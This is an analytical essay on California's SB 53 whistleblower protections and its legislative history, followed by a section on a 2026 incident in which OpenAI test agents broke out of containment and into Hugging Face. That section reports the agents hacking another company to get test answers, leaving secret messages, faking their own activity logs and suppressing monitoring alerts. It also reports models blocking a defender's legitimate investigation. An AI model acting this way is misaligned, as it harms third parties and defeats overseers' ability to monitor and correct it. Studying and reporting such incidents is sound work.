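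Employees who are not "covered employees" under SB 53 may still be protected, depending on what they report. California's general whistleblower law, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (California Legislature, 2024), protects every employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that their report reveals a breach of the law. SB 53 explicitly preserves that right for these employees, including their right to report violations of SB 53 itself. A receptionist at OpenAI who discovers that the company has lied about a catastrophic risk can therefore tell a government agency and has legal protection, but only covered employees are protected if they report a terrible danger that breaks no law.

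The general law, section 1102.5, also does not protect employees if the company punishes them for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company might well claim that its test results are trade secrets. The chapter for covered employees contains no such exception. On the other hand, the general law forbids an employer to retaliate against someone because a family member reported a violation. This could matter in San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

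### One test result, two employees

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer plans to release a model next month. In a test, the model guides a person without scientific training through making and spreading a dangerous virus, with details that no public source provides. Two of the company's employees in California see the result. One is a safety evaluator whose job is to test for such dangers. The other is an engineer in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, who finds the result in a shared folder. Both believe the safeguards are too weak, but managers intend to release the model anyway.

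| Element | Safety evaluator | Pre-training engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Yes, because she assesses the risk of a listed incident | Probably not, unless managing such a risk is part of his job |
| Catastrophic risk | Yes, if the help could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | The same risk, but he has no right under SB 53 to report it as a danger |
| Specific and substantial danger | Probably, because she can point to a particular model, ability and release date | Irrelevant, because this standard applies only to covered employees |
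| Breach of the law | May report it | May also report it, under section 1102.5 |
| Recipients | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | For a breach: a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, a colleague who can investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| Anonymous channel | The company must let her use it | The company may exclude him |
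| Notice of rights | The company must give her one | SB 53 does not require one |
| Burden of proof after a dismissal | Shifts to the company once she shows that her report contributed | Shifts in the same way, but only if he reported a breach |
| Telling a newspaper | No protection | No protection |

The engineer's position depends on what the company has promised. If its published framework commits it to stronger safeguards before it releases a model with this ability, releasing the model without them would violate SB 53, and he could report it. His position would be weaker before the release, because section 1102.5 protects disclosing information that reveals a violation, and the company would not yet have committed one. It would help him if the company had already made a false statement, such as a claim on its website that its models cannot give such assistance.

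Suppose instead that the company has made no false statement and its framework allows the release. The engineer lacks statutory protection even for telling his own manager about the danger. He might still have a claim under judge-made law, because California courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this case law already gives AI employees significant rights. But Broad-Cavanagh writes in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* that such a claim often depends on whether a statute prohibits what the employer did. The engineer's safest course may be to make sure the evaluator has seen the result.

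The evaluator is in a much better position. If the company dismisses her three weeks after she writes to the Attorney General, the timing will help her show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But her protection does not by itself delay the model's release, and if the company has complied with its framework and told the truth, the Attorney General has no clear power to stop it.

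### The letter's four requests

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* addressed its requests to companies, not legislators, but SB 53 turns parts of three of those requests into law.

| Request in the letter | What SB 53 provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risks, and no loss of vested equity for such criticism | No contract may stop a covered employee from making a protected report. Agreements against public criticism remain possible, and the chapter does not mention vested equity | Partly met |
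| A verifiably anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Large developers must have an anonymous channel and inform their directors of its reports. Employees cannot verify their anonymity, and no independent organisation takes part | Partly met |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation | Protection for reports to regulators and inside the company, but not to the public or an independent organisation | Partly met |
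| No retaliation for sharing confidential information publicly after other processes have failed | Nothing | Unmet |

SB 53's clearest improvement is its ban on contracts that prevent protected reports. California's general whistleblower law refers only to an employer's rules, regulations and policies, but under SB 53 a frontier developer can no longer use an exit agreement to stop its safety staff from going to the Attorney General. A court would presumably treat cancelling someone's equity because of a protected report as retaliation, although the chapter does not define that word. The letter also asked for protection for former employees, whom SB 53 does not mention.

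Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists journalists or the public among the recipients of protected disclosures, and SB 53 makes no exception for an emergency. The text therefore does not support Luskin's description of the clauses as protecting employees who warn the public. The list of recipients also omits outside evaluators, which is relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. SB 53 would not have protected the signatories of the 2024 letter for publishing it, because the letter was a public statement.

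The state might not publish what insiders tell it. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law because, in the legislature's view, they could contain information that threatens public safety. That concern is reasonable when a report explains how to get a model to help with a weapon. The Attorney General may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

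Employees still have one protected route to the public. Section 1102.5 covers testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing, so an employee could describe a breach of SB 53 to legislators in open session, but only if a committee wanted to ask about it.

The tobacco papers and Haugen's documents had their effect because outsiders could read them. SB 53 would not help an insider who leaked records in the same way today. The law encourages employees to come forward with evidence, as in those cases, but directs that evidence to officials who may keep it confidential. It could therefore inform the state effectively without producing a public scandal.

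### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The whistleblower clauses predate the exposures that seem to explain them, which were Vox's report on OpenAI's exit agreements on 17 May 2024 and the right-to-warn letter on 4 June. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, on 7 February 2024, according to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024). By April, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) barred developers from preventing or punishing reports to the Attorney General. It protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on dangerous capabilities, required an anonymous internal process with monthly updates, and let the Attorney General publish a complaint when that served the public interest.

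The April version protected only reports that a developer was breaking the bill's own rules. On 18 June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with three paragraphs from the letter and recorded Wiener's commitment to keep working on the whistleblower protections. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August. According to Broad-Cavanagh, the final version also protected employees who reported that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", whether or not the developer had broken a rule. The signatories had complained that ordinary whistleblower law covers only illegal activity, so their letter is a plausible cause of this change. In September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote to Newsom in support of the bill.

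Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he asked a group of experts for advice.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the experts had finished. By late March, the draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Whistleblower protection was thus among the first parts of the vetoed bill that Wiener tried to save, probably because it had been one of the easier ones to defend.

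In June 2025, the experts published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which called whistleblower protections a key instrument for increasing transparency. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report suggested that legislators consider extending protection beyond reports of illegal conduct. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps insiders raise concerns, quotes the experts as treating the coverage of contractors as an open question. They wrote that broader coverage "may provide stronger accountability benefits but also imposes greater cost", because companies might need more reporting channels. The Initiative rejected this reasoning. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the experts had recommended protecting contractors, which seems to overstate their position.

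The experts also argued that the tobacco industry's history showed why companies should be open about their internal risk assessments and research, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that argument to legislators. The tobacco papers of the 1990s were therefore part of the case for an AI law thirty years later, though not as evidence against any AI company.

Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, Wiener made or agreed to amendments that weakened the bill. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, allowed only covered employees to claim protection for reporting dangers that break no law, and cut the maximum penalty for developers from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to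 $500 million.

Some changes since March had broadened the protections. The threshold for deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk had fallen from more than 100 to more than 50, and the ban on restrictive rules and policies now also covered contracts.

It is unclear who asked for the September cuts. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. His staff acknowledged that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

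### How far exposure produced the clauses

Most of the whistleblower clauses were already in Wiener's bill in April 2024, before the public knew about the exit agreements, so exposure did not create the clauses. California would probably have considered some version of them without it. SB 53's official findings credit the expert report and testimony at legislative hearings, and do not mention the letter.

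Exposure probably made the clauses broader. The protection for reporting dangers that break no law is the strongest evidence, because it addresses the signatories' main complaint and entered SB 1047 only after legislators had read their letter. The experts' advice then gave Wiener an independent reason to include it in SB 53. The ban on restrictive contracts is weaker evidence. OpenAI's exit agreements were the best-known example of the problem, but lawyers might have noticed the gap in the general law without them.

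The clauses are therefore a modest case of exposure-driven regulation. As with Kefauver's drug bill, insiders strengthened an existing proposal. Almost 16 months and a veto came between the letter and the signing of SB 53, giving the companies time to narrow the result. The clauses also concern catastrophic risk rather than injuries to users, unlike California's chatbot law, signed two weeks later. But the exposure that helped the clauses pass was mainly about how a company treated its staff, not a particular catastrophic danger.

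### Criticisms and replies

Critics object most often to the narrow coverage. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, was concerned that the last-minute change left out contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous abilities, and outside auditors. Gandhi replied that if too many people were protected, more would use the protections unfairly against companies, and that the bill had to balance protecting the public with protecting trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the limit but accepts that safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports.

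That argument supports listening to safety staff first, but it doesn't justify leaving everyone else open to dismissal. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect employees and contractors who report hazards, even when no one has broken the law, although Wiener called SB 53's protection for reports of dangers that break no law "a very bold new step". New York's general whistleblower law also covers contractors and dangers to public safety, so the state did not need a special rule for AI companies.

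The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected for the opposite reason. They argued that existing law was enough, that California should not rewrite its whistleblower rules for a single industry, and that researchers often disagree about what is risky. The last point has some force, since a company cannot easily tell in advance which worries a court will consider reasonable. But existing law was not enough, because Section 1102.5 does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. The groups also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Broad-Cavanagh, that act protects employees of publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries who report fraud and certain similar misconduct. It did not cover OpenAI because OpenAI was a private company.

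The high thresholds could discourage people who should come forward. The Institute for Law & AI observes that, read literally, the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. It also excludes a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates what the law requires, since reasonable cause is enough. But an employee may not want to risk a career on a court's view of what was reasonable.

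Critics also consider the penalty for retaliation far too small. The $1 million penalty applies to violations of the rules for developers, not the whistleblower chapter. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, which even the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer earns in about ten minutes. The $10,000 penalty, which goes to the employee, comes from section 1102.5 and applies to violations "of this section". A covered employee whom a company punishes for reporting a danger that breaks no law may therefore not qualify for it.

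Defenders can answer that private lawsuits are the real deterrent. Greenberg Traurig tells companies that employees may sue for damages, court orders and lawyers' fees, and that failing to comply may be costly. Luskin thinks the vague remedies will lead to long and expensive litigation, and notes that companies can still require employees to arbitrate disputes privately. The stalled AI Whistleblower Protection Act would void such arbitration agreements.

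The most serious criticism is that officials who receive a report may lack the authority to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking SB 53, but has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. Existing authority therefore covers a company's honesty and promises better than the safety of its model. Even this authority could be lost if federal law pre-empts SB 53.

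Ganz, who studies AI whistleblowing, and Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that developers do not have to reveal the details of a danger before it causes harm. The burden of reporting it therefore falls on individuals who may lose their jobs. They nevertheless hope the law will force California to build expertise, because officials who receive a report about a biological weapon must be able to understand and verify it. In a survey by Koch's organisation, every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

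They also suggest that the Office of Emergency Services could specify in detail what companies must assess. The statute gives little support for this, since it requires the office to set up a mechanism for submitting summaries but does not expressly let it dictate their contents. A legislature that wanted officials to act on warnings would probably have to pass a new law giving them that power.

### The record since January 2026

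Few companies were clearly subject to the law when it took effect. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown because companies have kept training larger models. According to Ganz and Koch, the Attorney General's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

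Outsiders cannot reliably count the employee reports made during the law's first year, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General's first annual summary, due in 2027, should show whether employees are using the new protections. It must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets, so it may reveal little about what employees reported.

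## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It was the first publicly known attack of its kind. The first news of this very serious failure came from Hugging Face, whereas SB 53's whistleblower clauses rely on an insider to report a failed safeguard. Many people called the breach a "warning shot", meaning a minor accident that reveals the danger of a major one.

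### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one built only for internal research. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do, but had tried to keep them off the open internet. The models got onto it anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and broke in to get them, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

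The attack on Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July. Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had found that a system of autonomous AI agents carried out the attack but did not know whose agents they were, and it had already reported the attack to law enforcement. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

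OpenAI wrote at the time that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true but flattering, because Hugging Face had caught the attack at least three days before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

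The known damage grew over the following weeks, though nobody was physically hurt. Hugging Face had first reported access to some internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. A Reuters story in the AI Incident Database identified another victim as a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took complete control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. It also reports that they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

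The break-in did not help the models with the test. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the answer. They carried on because they had read online that the test also checked how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, because it had sometimes rewarded models for answers they got by cheating.

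### A company as the victim

Hugging Face was an identifiable victim, but not the kind that moves a Senate hearing. Megan Garcia could tell senators about her son, who died after talking to a chatbot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and for details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had also supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's announcement, which presented the two companies as partners. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought OpenAI was lucky that its models had hit another AI company and not ordinary people, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

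OpenAI's technical report contains damning details, including the ignored alert and the flawed training, but OpenAI published it voluntarily. A leaked memo with the same details would probably have hurt the company more, because reporters could have asked why OpenAI had not disclosed them.

This openness had limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, published an independent report on the same day. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that OpenAI had restricted their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups had also agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failures. So outsiders investigated the models' behaviour much more thoroughly than the company's. *How OpenAI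 Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

### Whether "rogue" was the right word

The Guardian, Wired and Scientific American all used "rogue" in their headlines. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) also wrote that the agent "ran amok". On the same day the magazine published Stokel-Walker's article, in which Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected both expressions. He thought the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked. Hobbhahn thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He also disagreed that the agent had simply followed instructions, because hacking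 another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

They disagreed mostly about the word "rogue". Neither believed that the model had turned against its makers, and both thought OpenAI had been careless. The word may even have helped OpenAI a little, because it shifts blame to the model. Woodward's account focuses on the company, which told a powerful system to hack things and did not contain it properly. He called this "probably slightly reckless".

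Most people could follow the basic story of an AI that escaped from a test and broke into a company to steal the answers, but it was harder to explain what the breach meant for them. *A big week for AI denialism*, a Platformer column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes three ways readers dismissed the breach. Some thought it was a marketing stunt to show off a powerful model. Others argued that there was nothing to fear because software has no intentions, or that the model was only imitating hacker stories in its training data. The column replies that a company whose data an AI system has stolen will not much care whether the system is conscious or where it got the idea.

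Marcus Hutchins, a well-known security researcher, shared the anonymous readers' suspicion of marketing. He told Straight Arrow News in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's post was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had a point about the tone, but a stunt is very unlikely, given that there was a police report and the victim went public first.

Even officials got the story slightly wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, when the model had in fact escaped. The breach was therefore only partly understandable to the public. People could picture the event, but to be frightened by it they had to imagine the same thing happening to a hospital or a power grid, whereas a photograph of a child harmed by thalidomide was frightening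 on its own.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the breach. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. The fourth, which concerns a model that deceives its developer, applies only if three conditions are all met.

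| Part of the definition | Evidence in July | Evidence after 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | Unclear. The models had evaded restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden this | Stronger. METR reported that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs |
| It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not escape | Little changed |
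| The incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful, because the damage was limited | Still doubtful, though OpenAI now called the breach a "warning shot" |

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity breach. The office's view is defensible because catastrophic risk is so uncertain, but it took that view 16 days before OpenAI and METR published the facts about deception. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this problem. An incident report should produce the evidence that officials need, but these laws require much of that evidence to exist before anyone has to file a report.

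A compulsory report would also have been short. The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI would have had 15 days to send it, but it publicly disclosed more than that within two days of its own alert.

SB 53 might also have applied because it requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Platformer points out that OpenAI promises in its framework to "halt further development" of a model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-defended systems, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI uses that document to comply with SB 53, breaking the promise would violate the law. OpenAI may well have kept the promise, since it deactivated the research model after the breach.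 Fortune (2026) reports that it also paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model that had reached the critical threshold.

The sponsors of two stronger bills argued that their versions would have worked better. Scott Wiener believed that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that New York's legislature had passed a version requiring disclosure of such events, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Both were defending their own work, but SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and an auditor might have asked about the warnings in May and June. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said of California's current law, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

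### Which authorities acted

Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. The states did more. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency in August, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month. California opened an investigation in September and had served its own subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other developers.

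California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays a BBC report that this seems to be the first suit by a state over the breach. The eight states that had sued OpenAI in October mentioned the breach but complained mainly about injuries to users. California bases its case on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are both much older than SB 53.

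Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, explains that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing. But Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports an allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report of the suit did not explain what those incidents were.

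The suit draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October admission that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The nuisance claim could matter more than the penalties. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a nuisance because it could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. If a court agrees, state officials would have some authority over catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens and without a new law. The argument is ambitious, and a judge may reject it. For now, the suit is an attempt to enforce existing law, as the states' case against Meta was. California sued less than four months after OpenAI's admission, while the states took about two years to sue Meta after the Facebook disclosures.

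### Whether only a disaster will bring regulation

The Hugging Face breach was frightening and real but did little damage, which makes it a useful test of the belief that governments will do nothing serious about AI until it causes something like Chernobyl or the September 2001 attacks. Many people who worry about AI hold this belief, and a few even hope for such an event, provided it is small enough to survive.

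Opponents of the belief argue that concern about AI has been growing for years without a disaster, and quickly since the start of 2026. They say job losses might create the political will to restrain AI even if no system ever escapes. Milder incidents and public statements by experts can also alert people to the danger, and many people have simply not been paying attention.

Their most interesting answer is that disasters such as Chernobyl are the wrong comparison. Politicians could usually wait for such disasters before acting, because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including the people in power, and might come without a smaller accident first. On this view, politicians who understood that would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second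 World War the United States and the Soviet Union both at least professed to want disarmament.

The nuclear comparison gives little support to the idea that understanding a danger is enough to bring about regulation. When the American government understood what an atomic bomb could do, it built one. The superpowers did not agree on a general treaty to limit nuclear tests until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Since that crisis was a near miss, the history does suggest that a bad enough scare can lead to regulation without a disaster.

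Others reply that most people do not hold such beliefs for logical reasons. They change their minds when something visceral happens, and find it hard to learn from history and even harder to learn from abstract predictions. But a detailed scenario, a film or even a video game about an AI catastrophe might also be visceral enough to change their minds. The experiments on Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal are evidence for part of this, since one vivid article raised support for regulation. But the article described a real event, and nobody knows whether fiction would have the same effect on voters, let alone on legislators.

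### The case against waiting for evidence

Both sides of that argument are about what will persuade politicians, while *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is more concerned with what politicians will be able to find out. The paper agrees that policy needs evidence, but argues that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to collect. Without rules, companies decide what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

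Evidence can also look reassuring before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without an accident before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers disregard warnings. Casper and colleagues add that industries have exploited calls for more evidence. A doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues compare this with a 2024 letter in which eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, partly on the grounds that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

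Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what a company may do, such as by banning a food ingredient, while process regulation governs how the company does it, such as by requiring nutrition labels. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks is a reason to pass process regulation straight away, because it produces the evidence legislators need to decide on bans and limits.

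The people they criticise might accept much of this. A group of 17 researchers who had called for "evidence-based" policy wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and a duty to report accidents hardly counts as one. A better objection is that reporting rules can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that a company that has to share information only when it carries out a risk assessment has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. To prevent this, they would set minimum standards for assessments and let companies submit some information anonymously.

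### What the following months bore out

People who think only a disaster leads to regulation would have predicted a lot of talk after the breach and no new law. Their opponents would have expected a milder scare to lead to a law once politicians understood it. Casper and colleagues made no forecast about legislation, but their argument implies that officials would learn only what OpenAI and its victims chose to tell them.

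The breach was followed by many calls for action. On the day after OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar's call for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and on 3 September Wiener, Bores and other legislators also called for a slowdown. Even OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reported the request on 24 August, a week before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year.

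By early December 2026, the breach appears to have led to no new binding rule for frontier developers. The companies were instead adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. Most members of Congress who had signed the letter against SB 1047 declined to comment on the attacks or did not reply to Mission Local. Two signers, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, though Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blamed for the breach. This does not look like a government preparing for war. It would be a weak reply for opponents of the disaster theory to say that these politicians have not yet understood the danger, because that could explain any amount of inaction.

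Some in the industry drew the opposite lesson from the breach. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the company used a Chinese model with downloadable weights instead. Within days, Nvidia formed an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open models as security tools. Platformer judged the alliance to be mostly a lobbying effort against restrictions on open models.

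The pessimists have been right about legislation so far, but it is too early to say whether they will stay right. California's chatbot law came 12 months after Garcia's lawsuit, and less than five months have passed since the breach. The pessimists also did not foresee how much state attorneys general would do with existing law.

Casper and colleagues' argument has held up best. What the public knows about the breach comes almost entirely from Hugging Face, from OpenAI and from investigators whose questions OpenAI had limited, as IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* had warned in its analysis of the state reporting laws. OpenAI admitted its role without any law compelling it, but by then Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and gone to the police. In May, OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website, and no news outlet reported it until Reuters did in September.

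## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the stalled Senate bill

Seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly explained why. Members of Congress who rarely speak about AI began calling for new rules, and reporters learned that senators were drafting a bill to let the government block unsafe models. By the end of September, talks on the bill had stopped.

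### What Coxon said

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he published seven posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person, and a self-improving one could do the research needed to build a better version of itself.

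In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not think private companies should make that decision alone. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) quotes his suggestion that the remedy might have to include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

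Coxon was closer to a public critic than a whistleblower, which is what Axios called him. In the interview published as *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, or about six weeks according to a claim repeated in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026). He must have known OpenAI much better, though the headlines were about Anthropic.

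Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and cited this as evidence that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, which he accused just as harshly. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could have made him forfeit that equity for criticizing the company. The scandal over those agreements produced no law, but it may have made posts like Coxon's less risky to write.

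### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, researching how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also safety researchers at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

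On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of "pacing" AI development, which he said did not mean "halting model training or technical progress". As paddo observes, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but not about the solution.

By then Coxon's opening post had 169 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two similar resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. The gap is so large that the comparison holds even though a view on X does not mean that anyone read the post, and one person can account for several views.

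Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or group statements with much the same message, some from more senior people. Paddo thinks the posts spread because current employees of the companies confirmed them, whereas earlier critics had mostly met with silence. This is plausible but untested. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems, which must also have made a warning about losing control easier to believe.

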